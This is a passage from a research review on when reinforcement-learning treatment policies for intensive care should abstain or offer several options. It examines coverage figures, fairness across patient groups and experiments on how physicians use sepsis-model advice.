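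Multiplying per-decision probabilities can give a misleading estimate of how many stays are affected. Under the clinicians' policy, a stay averages about 9.2 decisions, of which about 1.1 are unsupported. If unsupported decisions were independent, about 69% of nine-decision stays would include at least one. The actual share is 47.6%, because stays vary in length and unsupported treatments tend to occur together. An affected stay has 2.3 of them on average. For the same reason, a real policy that covers 90% of decisions may well cover every decision in more than 15% of long stays.

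The benchmark can't show how often a counting rule would find no supported action, because Choudhary and colleagues deleted every state in which no action passed the minimum. A counting rule would have to abstain in those states. The AI Clinician, whose design they followed, had 750 states, which suggests that they deleted about one state in twenty.

### Published figures

The table collects the shares that studies of the main rules have published.

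| Study | Problem | Rule | Threshold | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Sepsis | Near-optimality margin | 5%, at least 5 cases | Several options in 50% of states |
| Liu and colleagues | Sepsis | Significance test | 99% level | 69.9% of clinicians' actions rejected |
| Sharma and colleagues | Low blood pressure in intensive care | Count of similar cases | 50 cases within a radius of 10 | Abstains more than 95% of the time |
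| Joshi and colleagues | Artificial problem, diabetes simulator, HIV | Comparison with a modeled clinician | Tuned for each test | Abstains at 34–51% of decisions |
| Gutman and colleagues | Heart failure with failing kidneys | Probability of treatment | Below 0.21 or above 0.90 | Abstains in 13% of stays |
| Gutman and colleagues | The same | The same, plus an interval containing zero | Hidden reasons shift the odds by a factor of about 1.1 | Abstains in 35–39% of stays |
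| Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues | Massive transfusion after trauma | Overlapping confidence bounds | Chosen by estimated value | Leaves both options open for 15% of patients |
| Alif and colleagues | ICU-Sepsis benchmark | Count of cases | More than 20 | 12.1% of clinicians' decisions unsupported |

This table can't be used to rank the methods. Tang and colleagues' policy never abstains, so its 50% is the share of states where it offers a choice, not a loss of coverage. That share also counts each state once, however many patients pass through it. The figures from Liu and colleagues and from Alif and colleagues describe what clinicians did, not how often a policy would abstain.

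The heart failure and trauma studies each concern a single decision, so coverage is the same whether it is counted by decision, patient or stay. A sepsis stay involves many decisions, so the same abstention rates would leave far fewer stays fully covered. If a policy abstained independently at 37% of decisions, it would make recommendations at every decision in only about one in 4,000 stays of 18 decisions.

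Each study also tuned its own thresholds. A lower minimum count would make the hypotension policy abstain less often, so the 95% figure applies to the minimum used in that study, not to counting rules in general.

### Outcome against coverage

A curve is more informative than a single percentage. Its horizontal axis shows coverage, the share of decisions for which the policy makes a recommendation. Its vertical axis shows the estimated outcome for all patients when clinicians make the remaining decisions. The outcome at 0% coverage is what clinicians achieve alone, and at 100% it is what the policy achieves alone. Researchers trace the points in between by gradually relaxing the abstention threshold.

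The next table lists points on an invented curve for patients who each face one decision. The policy makes its highest-confidence recommendations first.

| Coverage | Average effect of the added recommendations | Survival, all patients | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 85.0% | 0% |
| 5% | +10 points | 85.5% | 36% |
| 20% | +4 points | 86.1% | 79% |
| 50% | +1 point | 86.4% | 100% |
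| 100% | −2 points | 85.4% | 29% |

Survival rises with coverage as long as the added recommendations help and falls once they do harm. It is highest at 50% coverage, but a hospital that wants fewer interruptions could stop at 20% and keep about four fifths of the gain. A study that reported only 0% and 100% coverage would show an improvement of 0.4 points and miss the 1.4-point improvement at 50%.

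A straight line between the outcomes at the two ends of the coverage range shows what abstaining at random would achieve. At 20% coverage, the line is at 85.08% and the policy reaches 86.1%. The distance above the line measures how well the rule chooses when to abstain. A policy could have a good outcome at low coverage and still lie on the line, in which case using its confidence scores would be no better than abstaining at random.

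The vertical axis must show outcomes for all patients, including those for whom the policy abstains. Some machine learning curves show results only for cases the model answers. With patients, such a curve can rise as coverage falls even if the policy changes no one's treatment. For example, a policy that copied the clinicians but made recommendations only for the healthiest fifth of patients would show excellent survival among those patients.

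Joshi and colleagues' diabetes simulation gives three points on a proper curve: 34.2 for the modeled clinician alone, 36.9 at 60% coverage and 13.2 for the fixed policy alone. A straight line between the first and last points gives about 21.6 at 60% coverage, so the rule clearly chose well when to defer. The line is only a rough guide here, because one decision affects the next.

No intensive-care study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published such a curve for real patients. The closest is the heart failure study by Gutman and colleagues, which compares a narrower and a wider deferral rule, but it gives only a few points and covers a single decision. Sharma and colleagues varied the minimum count in their grid world and found that, where several actions remained, a higher minimum led the policy to choose a better one more often. For intensive care, they report the result at only one setting.

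The equivalent plot for set-valued policies would show the worst-case value against the average number of options. Tang and colleagues report both quantities for a range of margins in their frozen-lake simulation. For sepsis, they give estimated values only for the single best action and a 5% margin, so a clinician can't tell whether a 2% margin would offer nearly as much choice with a smaller loss in value.

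### Is lost coverage lost benefit?

Recommendations that match what the clinician would have done anyway have no direct effect on the outcome. Wanjari reports how often a learned sepsis policy agrees with clinicians, and studies of abstention could report this figure alongside coverage. A policy that covers 80% of decisions but agrees with the clinician on 95% of those would change 4% of all decisions. One that covers 5% and agrees on 30% of those would change 3.5%, with far fewer recommendations for the clinician to read.

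A few recommendations can also provide most of the benefit if mistakes are as concentrated as in Sharma and colleagues' grid world, but doctors' errors may be less concentrated.

Some of the benefit lost with a stricter threshold may never have been real. Choudhary and colleagues built a second version of their benchmark that differed only in allowing actions with more than five recorded cases instead of more than 20.

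| | More than 5 cases | More than 20 cases | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, best policy | 96% | 88% | 77% |
| Survival, clinicians' policy | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Decisions per stay, best policy | 24.8 | 11.0 | 13.3 |

The stricter minimum appears to lower survival by eight percentage points. But the best policy under the looser minimum keeps patients in intensive care for about 99 hours on average, compared with 53 hours in the records. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that it exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. They scored each policy in the same model they used to calculate it, so any lucky outcomes that shaped its choices also raised its score.

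They tested this suspicion by removing actions at random and replacing each with a random choice among those that remained. Over 32 repetitions, the results varied more in the looser version, as one would expect if its best policy relied on a few rare actions. This supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of the eight points was due to chance, and some of the excluded treatments may really have helped.

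Abstention can remove much of a policy's potential benefit if it occurs where clinicians most need help. Suppose that 90% of decisions are routine and clinicians choose the worse treatment in 5% of them, while in the other 10% they choose it 40% of the time. Each wrong choice lowers the patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. A policy that makes recommendations only for the routine decisions covers 90% of all decisions, but 47% of the avoidable loss in survival comes from the decisions it leaves out.

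Abstention loses only the improvement that a recommendation would have made over the clinician's choice. If the records contain only six relevant cases, a forced recommendation might be no better than that choice, in which case abstaining loses nothing. A coverage figure doesn't measure this improvement, and off-policy evaluation, which tries to estimate it, is least reliable for such rare cases.

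A policy with fewer recommendations is easier to review. At five minutes per recommendation, checking one for every state in ICU-Sepsis would take about 59 hours, while checking the 33 regions in the first hypotension policy by Zhang and colleagues would take less than three. Sharma and colleagues' intensive-care version can't be reviewed this way before use, because it calculates each recommendation only when a new patient arrives.

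A system that abstains from choosing a treatment can still help the clinician. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that an abstaining policy can have greater clinical value than one that always acts, and that an uncertain system could also collect more information or narrow the set of treatments. For example, a sepsis system could request a new lactate measurement, or rule out a dose that the records show to be harmful without choosing among the rest. Counting both responses simply as abstentions would understate how much help the clinician received.

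## Does abstention fall on the patients the data represent poorly?

A coverage figure shows how often a policy abstains but not for which patients. Designers hope the policy abstains for unusual patients, about whom the records contain little data. Whether it does depends on what makes a patient unusual and whether the records capture that characteristic.

### Four meanings of "poorly represented"

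A patient has rare physiology if few recorded patients had similar measurements, for example a very low temperature together with a very high lactate. A treatment is rare if clinicians hardly ever gave it to similar patients, even if there were many such patients. A patient can also belong to a small demographic or diagnostic group, such as pregnant women with sepsis. A case is clinically complex if the patient's problems need conflicting treatments. For example, septic shock is usually treated with fluid, but heart failure is a reason to withhold it.

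These conditions often occur separately. A pregnant patient may have ordinary measurements, and patients with both septic shock and heart failure are common in intensive care. The table shows which conditions each rule can detect.

| Rule | Rare physiology | Rare treatment | Clinical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimality margin (Tang and colleagues) | no | only through a separate minimum count | no |
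| Significance test (Liu and colleagues) | only if the whole state is rare | yes, as a wide interval | sometimes, as a long list |
| Disagreement among networks (Nanayakkara and colleagues) | often | often | sometimes |
| Count within fixed states (Laroche and colleagues) | only if the whole state is rare | yes | no |
| Count within a radius (Sharma and colleagues) | yes, in the measurements it uses | yes | only if neighbors are few |
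| Probability of treatment (Gutman and colleagues) | no | yes | no |
| Interval containing zero (Gutman and colleagues) | only if it includes sampling error | only if it includes sampling error | yes, if the better treatment is unclear |
| Comparison with a modeled clinician (Joshi and colleagues) | depends on the prior | depends on the prior | only if the policy's treatment did badly in the records |

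A method that detects a condition does not always abstain. The significance test, for example, keeps a treatment on the list when it is rare.

The table has no column for small groups because none of these rules uses group membership. A rule abstains more often for pregnant patients only if their recorded measurements or treatments differ from those of other patients.

### How an unusual patient passes for a common one

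Liu and colleagues use 200 states, which hold an average of about 1,700 recorded steps each. Their clustering method assigns every patient to the nearest state, and they acknowledge that this applies to an outlier even if most of the cases in that state are very different. A counting rule would then treat all the cases in that state as evidence about the outlier.

Suppose a state contains 1,000 decisions, 20 of them for patients with advanced heart failure. Clinicians gave a large volume of fluid in 600 decisions, none of them for the patients with heart failure. If survival was highest with the large volume, a policy that requires at least 50 cases to recommend a treatment will recommend it to everyone in the state. For a patient with advanced heart failure, 600 cases appear to support the recommendation, but none of them involved a patient with that condition. If these patients had their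 own state, it would contain only 20 decisions, and the policy would abstain.

Recording the trait may not be enough when the policy counts neighbors. Suppose two patients differ by half a standard deviation on each of 29 measurements, which puts them 2.69 units apart. If one of them also has heart failure, coded as 1 instead of 0, the distance rises about 7%, to 2.87. Most of that patient's neighbors would still be people without heart failure. To prevent this, designers can give the trait a large weight or count only patients who share it.

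Missing measurements can also make a patient look ordinary. When a patient had no earlier value to carry forward, Liu and colleagues filled the gap with the population average. A patient whose dangerously high lactate was never measured therefore enters the calculation with an average value. Patients who have had fewer tests look more typical, so a counting rule is less likely to abstain for them.

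This matters most early in treatment. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be used in emergency departments and found that the model's inputs were often missing. A separate rule to abstain when too many inputs are missing would be a simple safeguard.

Researchers also remove some unusual patients before they train the policy. Zhang and colleagues cut each stay off at 72 hours because patients who stay longer "tend to be abnormal cases". Other studies exclude patients with very long stays or extreme fluid intake. The published abstention rate then describes only the patients who remain. A hospital could make the policy abstain for anyone the researchers would have excluded, but this is difficult when the criterion depends on something not yet known,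 such as how long the patient will stay.

A minimum count can fail at a later stage too. The 33 regions in the first hypotension policy by Zhang and colleagues ranged from 13 to 117,730 decision points. The largest held about a fifth of all the hours in the training data, so it could include many unusual patients. The smallest had only 13 decision points, even though each one needed at least 20 neighbors for each of two treatments, because the method finds neighbors with one measure of distance and forms regions with another. It then estimates the treatments' effects from the records within each region, so a patient can pass the minimum count and still get a recommendation based on very few cases.

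### Patients whose goals of care differ

The records may contain many patients with similar measurements but a different aim of treatment, such as those for whom a decision had been made to stop life-prolonging treatment. The data used by Nanayakkara and colleagues did not include these decisions. A policy that imitates recorded treatment can learn from such cases to reduce vasopressors for anyone with similar measurements, including a patient who should receive full treatment. A high count of similar cases does not prevent this error, because such decisions are common near death.

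Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested two models trained on MIMIC-III for this kind of error. They artificially changed a patient's measurements and checked whether the recommended dose changed as the sepsis guidelines would suggest. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign of worsening shock. The other, which they designed to avoid such errors, responded consistently. They point out that the usual evaluation measures can't reveal the problem because they give higher scores to models that recommend treatment similar to what was recorded.

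This test needs no outcome data, so researchers can run it even for a group with few patients. It can reveal implausible recommendations, but a policy that passes may still recommend the wrong dose for an unusual patient.

### Where a sepsis model gave its weakest advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examined how good a sepsis model's recommendations were for difficult patients. The model learned from 21,065 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Its 12 treatment options combine four choices for fluid (none, up to 1 liter, more than 1 liter, or diuretics to remove fluid) with no, one or several vasopressors.

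Every four hours, the model finds the 100 most similar recorded cases with a comparable illness score. It groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Sivaraman and colleagues describe no limit on how much these cases may differ from the patient, so even a very unusual patient is matched to 100 cases. If the model used only cases within a fixed distance of the patient, as the method of Sharma and colleagues does, such a patient would have few matches and the policy could abstain.

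On 6,928 patients not used in training, the model's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Survival scored +15 and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. If the whole gain came from survival, it would mean about ten more survivors per 100 patients, which is implausible for a change in fluids and vasopressors alone. The differences between patient groups are probably more informative than the overall gain, although both come from the same importance-sampling method.

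Sivaraman and colleagues defined four overlapping groups. A patient belonged to a group if its criterion applied in at least 20% of the patient's four-hour blocks.

| Group | Criterion | Share of patients | Model minus clinicians | Difference from other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverging options | Plausible treatments at least two steps apart on the grid | 39.9% | −1.43 | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
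| Many abnormal values | Abnormal results in at least five of eight organ systems or test categories | 21.1% | −2.98 | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| Many options | At least four plausible treatments | 15.9% | −1.70 | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
| High illness score | SOFA score, which measures organ failure, of 10 or more | 26.3% | +2.37 | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

The model did significantly worse for patients with diverging options or many abnormal values than for other patients, but not significantly worse than the clinicians in either group (p = 0.72 and p = 0.43). Its advantage therefore shrank for these patients, but the data don't show that its advice was more harmful than usual care.

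A high illness score alone made almost no difference, possibly because the model compares patients with others who have similar scores. But its predictions of death were least accurate for patients with high scores. If we pick one patient who died and one who survived from this group, the model gives the patient who died the higher risk 67.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% overall and 73.1% among patients with diverging options. Checking predictive accuracy alone would therefore have singled out patients with high scores instead of those with diverging options.

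Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that diverging options and many abnormal values make the best treatment harder to predict. The way the model uses its 100 cases may add to the problem, because four plausible treatments may leave only about 25 cases for each. If the true death rate is 20% under all four, each estimated death rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the lowest of the four will be about 8 points too low on average. The model would then choose largely by chance. This matters more if the options include both a large volume of fluid and a diuretic than if they are two similar doses.

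A wide spread of options was therefore a warning sign. A set-valued policy might present the same spread as freedom to choose, when abstaining could be better. The number of options may be just as good a warning sign, since the two estimated differences, −4.78 and −4.83, are nearly the same. The p-value is higher for the number of options at least partly because that group is smaller.

Sivaraman and colleagues did not test a policy that abstains whenever its options diverge. Such a policy would affect at least 40% of patients, though not at every decision. It would also need a threshold for single decisions, but the study classified patients by their whole stay.

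If the 39.9% of patients with diverging options lose 1.43 points and the others gain 3.40, the average gain is 1.47 points, about half of the reported overall gain of 2.97. This is probably because importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose clinicians agreed with the model. Clinicians agreed with it less often for patients with diverging options (61.0% for fluid and 81.8% for vasopressors) than for patients overall (67.6% and 90.5%). A policy's average result can therefore look good partly because difficult patients get less weight.

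### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

In selective prediction, a model predicts a known answer, such as a diagnosis, and abstains if its confidence is low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Abstention improved average accuracy on all five, but it helped the groups with the lowest accuracy least and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

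In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task on hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

Accuracy can fall in this way if a model is often confident and wrong. Suppose a model is right for 50 of the 100 patients in a group. It is right in 20 of the 60 cases where its confidence is high and in 30 of the 40 where its confidence is low. Abstaining on those 40 cases removes mostly correct answers, so accuracy falls from 50% on the whole group to 33% on the remaining 60.

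Jones and colleagues also give a medical example, in which models that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays can learn to rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to drain it, and so tend to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated. In this task, abstaining more often sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy for the group on which the model did worst.

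Abstention improved accuracy in every group when Jones and colleagues had already trained the models to perform about equally well across groups. Such training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. The result suggests that an abstention threshold cannot make up for a model that performs badly on one group.

These experiments had known correct answers, while treatment records don't show which treatment would have been best. The same failure could still occur in a treatment policy. If the policy is confidently wrong about a group, it will rarely abstain for that group, so a low abstention rate doesn't show that its recommendations for the group are good.

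A high abstention rate can also be a problem. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyze abstention in lending and in predicting reoffending under UK law. They argue that applying the same uncertainty threshold to everyone can send members of under-represented groups to unaided human decisions more often. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and add a warning to uncertain ones, but acknowledge that this may not improve decisions.

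Abstention disadvantages people less in intensive care than in lending, because a clinician is already treating the patient, whereas a loan applicant may have to wait for a manual review.

A high abstention rate may also come from a correctable error. Suppose a model abstains when its predicted risk of death is between 32% and 68%. If it predicts 40% for every patient in a group whose true risk is 10%, it abstains for the whole group. Correcting the predictions would remove these abstentions without changing that range.

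Forcing abstention rates to be equal across groups would not solve the problem, because a policy may have good reason to abstain more often for one group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a rule that abstains only if the data contradict both possible answers for a group. Small groups rarely have enough data to contradict either answer, so the rule keeps making predictions for them. This may be reasonable if abstention is a disadvantage, but when a treatment is risky, a lack of data is a good reason to abstain.

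### What medical studies report by group

No study of an abstaining policy in intensive care seems to have published abstention rates by patient group. In education, *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports rates by student group for a model that predicts whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. At an overall abstention rate of 20%, the rates by gender were between 19% and 22%. By school year, they rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the increase to harder questions and does not regard it as unfair. This explanation is plausible, but the rates alone don't show it, and comparing younger and older students on equally difficult questions would be a better test.

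Even outside medicine, studies do not routinely check whether abstention rates differ between groups. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which tests an abstaining model on tasks such as estimating age from photographs, acknowledges that its rates may differ but does not check. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* says that most studies examine only broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones.

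The closest study in intensive care examined a policy that never abstains. Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, rebuilt a published sepsis model and compared its recommendations for 74 patients with pregnancy-related diagnoses to those for a comparison group of 370 other patients of similar age and the same sex. The model recommended similar doses for both groups. Clinicians had given the comparison group slightly more vasopressors.

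Carey and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that the model is fair and safe for pregnant patients, though they call for more data. They argue that similar treatment is the safest choice while doctors disagree on whether these patients need different care. But a model without pregnancy among its inputs would recommend similar doses to patients with similar measurements, whether or not this was right. Some normal values, including the white blood cell count, differ in pregnancy, so the same measurement can mean something different. The group of 74 patients is also too small to test safety. About 30% died within 90 days, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 40%.

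Case counts also depend on how clinicians treated each group. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) presents a method for finding differences in sepsis treatment by gender, race and insurance in MIMIC-IV. If clinicians gave one group vasopressors half as often as other patients in the same condition, a counting rule applied within that group would reject vasopressors more often. The rule might then recommend "no vasopressor" because many cases support it, and so repeat the undertreatment instead of abstaining.

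Similar treatment rates don't guarantee similar evidence either. In the stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, 87–92% of patients in every age and sex group received statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Only 22% of all patients had a probability of treatment between 10% and 90%, and the study concludes that this limitation applies equally to every group. That doesn't follow from the treatment rates, because a rate of 88% could mean that every patient had an 88% chance of getting the drug, or that 88% were certain to get it and the rest were certain not to. The records allow a comparison of treatment with no treatment for every patient in the first case and for none in the second.

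Training can also target the group that fares worst. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for hospitals instead of patient groups, because a policy that does well on average may still do badly at one hospital. The paper applies the method to treatment decisions in multiple sclerosis, without abstention. Its guarantee depends on the hospital with the fewest records. If one hospital has 100 patients and nine others have 10,000 each, adding another large hospital does not improve the guarantee. Pooling data from similar hospitals helps, but it introduces error if patients at those hospitals respond differently to treatment.

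### An audit of one group

Suppose a sepsis policy covers 10,000 decisions, 5% of them for patients on long-term dialysis. It abstains on 68% of the decisions for these patients and on 28% of the others.

| | Dialysis patients | Other patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Abstentions | 340 (68%) | 2,660 (28%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Recommendations | 160 (32%) | 6,840 (72%) | 7,000 (70%) |

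The policy abstains more than twice as often for dialysis patients, so a study could truthfully report that abstention is concentrated on this group. But these patients account for only 11% of all abstentions because there are few of them. The policy still makes a recommendation at 32% of the decisions for these patients, and those 160 recommendations could do the most harm.

The average result would probably not reveal such harm. If each recommendation lowers survival by 5 percentage points for dialysis patients and raises it by 1 point for others, average survival still rises by about 0.9 points.

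The difference in rates may also come entirely from differences in severity of illness. Suppose the policy abstains at 80% of decisions for patients in shock and at 20% for everyone else. If 80% of the decisions for dialysis patients concern shock, compared with about 13% for other patients, the overall abstention rates would be 68% and 28%, even though the policy abstains equally often for both groups at the same severity. Equal rates at the same severity would still not show that the recommendations suit dialysis patients.

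The 500 decisions may come from only about 28 patients with 18 decisions each, which would make them weaker evidence than 500 independent decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the abstention rate would be about 64% to 72% if the decisions were independent, but about 51% to 85% if the policy abstained on either all or none of each patient's decisions.

A study should therefore publish these figures for each group:

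- the number of patients and decisions, including how many patients the researchers excluded and why
- the abstention rate, with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated decisions by patient
- the abstention rate among patients of similar severity
- the reasons for abstaining, such as too few cases or no clear difference between treatments
- the share of inputs that were missing
- the estimated outcome under the policy and under the clinicians, with the effective sample size
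- the number of cases behind each recommendation that come from the group itself.

The groups should include patients with unusual measurements and patients with complex conditions, as well as demographic groups. Researchers can identify patients with unusual measurements by their distance from the nearest recorded cases, and complex patients by criteria like those of Sivaraman and colleagues.

The most direct check on a recommendation for patients hidden in a common state, such as those with advanced heart failure, is to count the cases from their own group. A small group will often have too few cases to estimate an outcome, but the count can still show that the recommendation has no basis in that group.

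## What do clinicians do with several options, or with none?

Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that clinicians choose from the options a policy lists and that, when it abstains, they decide as they would have without it. Experiments suggest that both assumptions can be wrong.

### One recommendation, a list or a warning

Sivaraman and colleagues, whose sepsis model gave weaker advice for complex patients, ran a randomized experiment on how physicians use that advice. They registered the design and analysis before collecting data. Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical-care physicians each read four to six written cases and chose a treatment for the next four hours.

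The six cases came from real patients in MIMIC-IV and were selected because they were difficult. One patient was a 71-year-old man with heart failure, on a ventilator and two vasopressors, whose oxygen levels kept dropping while he received 3 litres of fluid in a day. For each case, physicians had 14 to 16 choices, which included the model's 12 treatments and a few conditional plans, such as giving up to a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond.

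Each physician received advice in one of three formats, assigned at random:

- the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar patients
- two or three "options to consider", with the lowest death rates
- one to three "options to avoid", with the highest death rates.

Each physician also decided one randomly selected case without advice, which gave 225 unaided decisions for comparison.

Five experienced critical-care physicians had rated every choice from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the model's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. One to four treatments per case met this standard. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often decisions would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

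| Format | Optimal decisions | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

The odds of an optimal decision were about twice as high with one recommendation as with options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). This was the only significant difference. No format differed significantly from unaided decisions, though one recommendation came closest, with a lead of 9 points (p = 0.077). Its 8-point lead over the list was also not significant (p = 0.14).

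The published confidence intervals for these last two odds ratios, 1.10 to 2.58 and 1.04 to 2.34, exclude 1, which would normally mean a significant difference. But Sivaraman and colleagues apparently corrected only the p-values for multiple comparisons, not the intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether one recommendation is better than a list. It also doesn't show that lists are useless, since the odds ratio for a list against no advice was 1.08 (interval 0.72 to 1.63).

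The registered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal decisions, also found that showing one recommendation worked better than showing options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Another analysis counted a treatment as good enough if it had the top rating for the case or a rating of at least 6. After adjustment for the quality of the advice, showing one recommendation worked better than both other formats and no advice. This is the best evidence for a single recommendation, but it comes from one of several alternative analyses.

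### How physicians improved on poor advice

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the model advising them. To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues located each decision on the grid of fluid and vasopressor choices and classified it as matching a treatment the model had mentioned, one step away from it ("adjacent"), or further off. They also divided the cases by whether following the advice would have led to good decisions.

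| Format and quality of advice | Treatment chosen | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation, good | Adjacent | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| One recommendation, poor | Adjacent | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| Options to consider, good | On the list | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| Options to consider, poor | On the list | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Options to consider, poor | Adjacent | 42.1% | 38.2% |

When a single recommendation was poor, physicians moved towards it but often chose a treatment one step short of it. The increase in these adjacent choices was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but it differed significantly from the decrease under good advice. When a list of recommended options was poor, physicians chose treatments from it about ten times as often as they would have unaided, and they did not move to adjacent ones. When the model's list of options to avoid included a good treatment, the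 share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

In one case, a woman with pneumonia had falling blood pressure although she was already on a vasopressor. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 18 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to add a vasopressor and withhold fluid, a plan similar to the recommended one but not the same. In another case, they were 24 points more likely to choose a conditional vasopressor plan, which the model could not have suggested because none of its 12 treatments were conditional.

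Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians reassess the patient when they disagree with a simple recommendation, while a list takes effort to interpret. Some of the physicians' comments fit this explanation. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of these had seen one recommendation. Six disliked getting divergent options, and five of these had seen a list of options to consider. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The numbers are small, and physicians rated the three formats about equally usable.

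Four participants took the output to mean that there was no right answer, three of them after seeing options to consider. That would make sense if the listed treatments were nearly equal, but the model could have listed several because it couldn't tell which was best.

The analysis of adjacent treatments is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers added it after collecting the data and it uses six cases. Partly following poor advice helps only if the best treatment is close to the recommended one. In these cases it usually was, since adjacent treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. But if the model recommends more than a litre of fluid for a patient who needs a diuretic, a physician who compromises on a smaller volume still gives the wrong treatment.

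The formats are also hard to compare in this way because a list of three treatments covers more of the grid than one recommendation. A physician who moves one step away from the first option may end up at the second, and the analysis would count this as choosing from the list.

In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues found that clinicians often "negotiated" with a sepsis recommendation, following some parts while rejecting or delaying others. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*, 24 intensive-care clinicians talked through four cases each, and most negotiated at least once. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) examined how AI recommendations change doctors' prescriptions. According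 to the 2026 paper by Sivaraman and colleagues, previous evaluations of this kind measured whether clinicians accepted the advice, regardless of how good it was. The newer experiment could show that adapting the advice sometimes improved the decision.

A near-optimal set guarantees a limited loss only if clinicians choose from it. In the experiment, 61.5% of the decisions made with a list were for treatments not on it, and the share was still 43% when the list was good.

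### Why the experiment does not settle the case for sets

The lists in the experiment were not near-optimal sets, because no margin limited how much worse the second and third treatments could be than the first. Some of the differences between the treatments' estimated death rates were probably due to chance. Each list always included the single recommendation, and choosing from the list would have led to optimal decisions no more often than following that recommendation.

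A fairer test of sets could use the expert panel's ratings. In some cases the panel rated several treatments as equally good, and in every case it rated at least three as likely to help. Researchers could show some physicians all the top-rated treatments and others just one. Any difference in decision quality would come from the format, because every treatment shown would be a good one.

Written cases also remove the main reason for offering a choice, which is that clinicians can use what they see at the bedside. In the experiment, all the physicians read the same description and could not notice anything it left out.

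The results may not apply to routine cases, where a list might contain two similar doses instead of opposite treatments. The participants were also unusual, as about one in seven of the 1,691 physicians in the recruitment pool took part, and more than three quarters of those worked at university-affiliated hospitals. Finally, the outcome was the opinion of a panel, which had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments because its members' ratings differed so much.

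### When the alternatives really are equivalent

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of offering several options that were about equally good by design. In the experiment, 402 US primary care physicians read two cases. In one, the physician was about to prescribe an opioid for back pain. In the other, the physician planned to refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon. Physicians could keep the plan or choose an alternative that included an anti-inflammatory drug. The control group saw one such alternative and the other group saw two or more, drawn at random from a list of drugs with similar benefits and risks.

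| Alternatives offered | Chose an alternative |
|---|---|
| Both cases, one | 44.0% |
| Both cases, two or more | 62.1% |
| Opioid case, one | 30.5% |
| Opioid case, two | 55.2% |
| Opioid case, three | 58.8% |
| Opioid case, four | 55.2% |

The overall difference was significant (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). This result contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment, in which the share of physicians who chose an alternative fell from 47% to 28% when a second drug was offered. The experimenters concluded that a harder choice makes doctors stick with the current plan.

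Careless answers can't explain the result in the opioid case. If every physician had picked at random, adding a second alternative would have raised the share choosing an alternative from 50% to 67%, a gain of 17 points. The actual gain was 25 points. Random picking would also have produced further gains with three and four alternatives.

However, women made up 58% of the control group and 41% of the other group, a difference that random assignment would produce less than once in a thousand trials. The main analysis did not adjust for gender, so its estimate is less secure than one would expect from a trial of this size.

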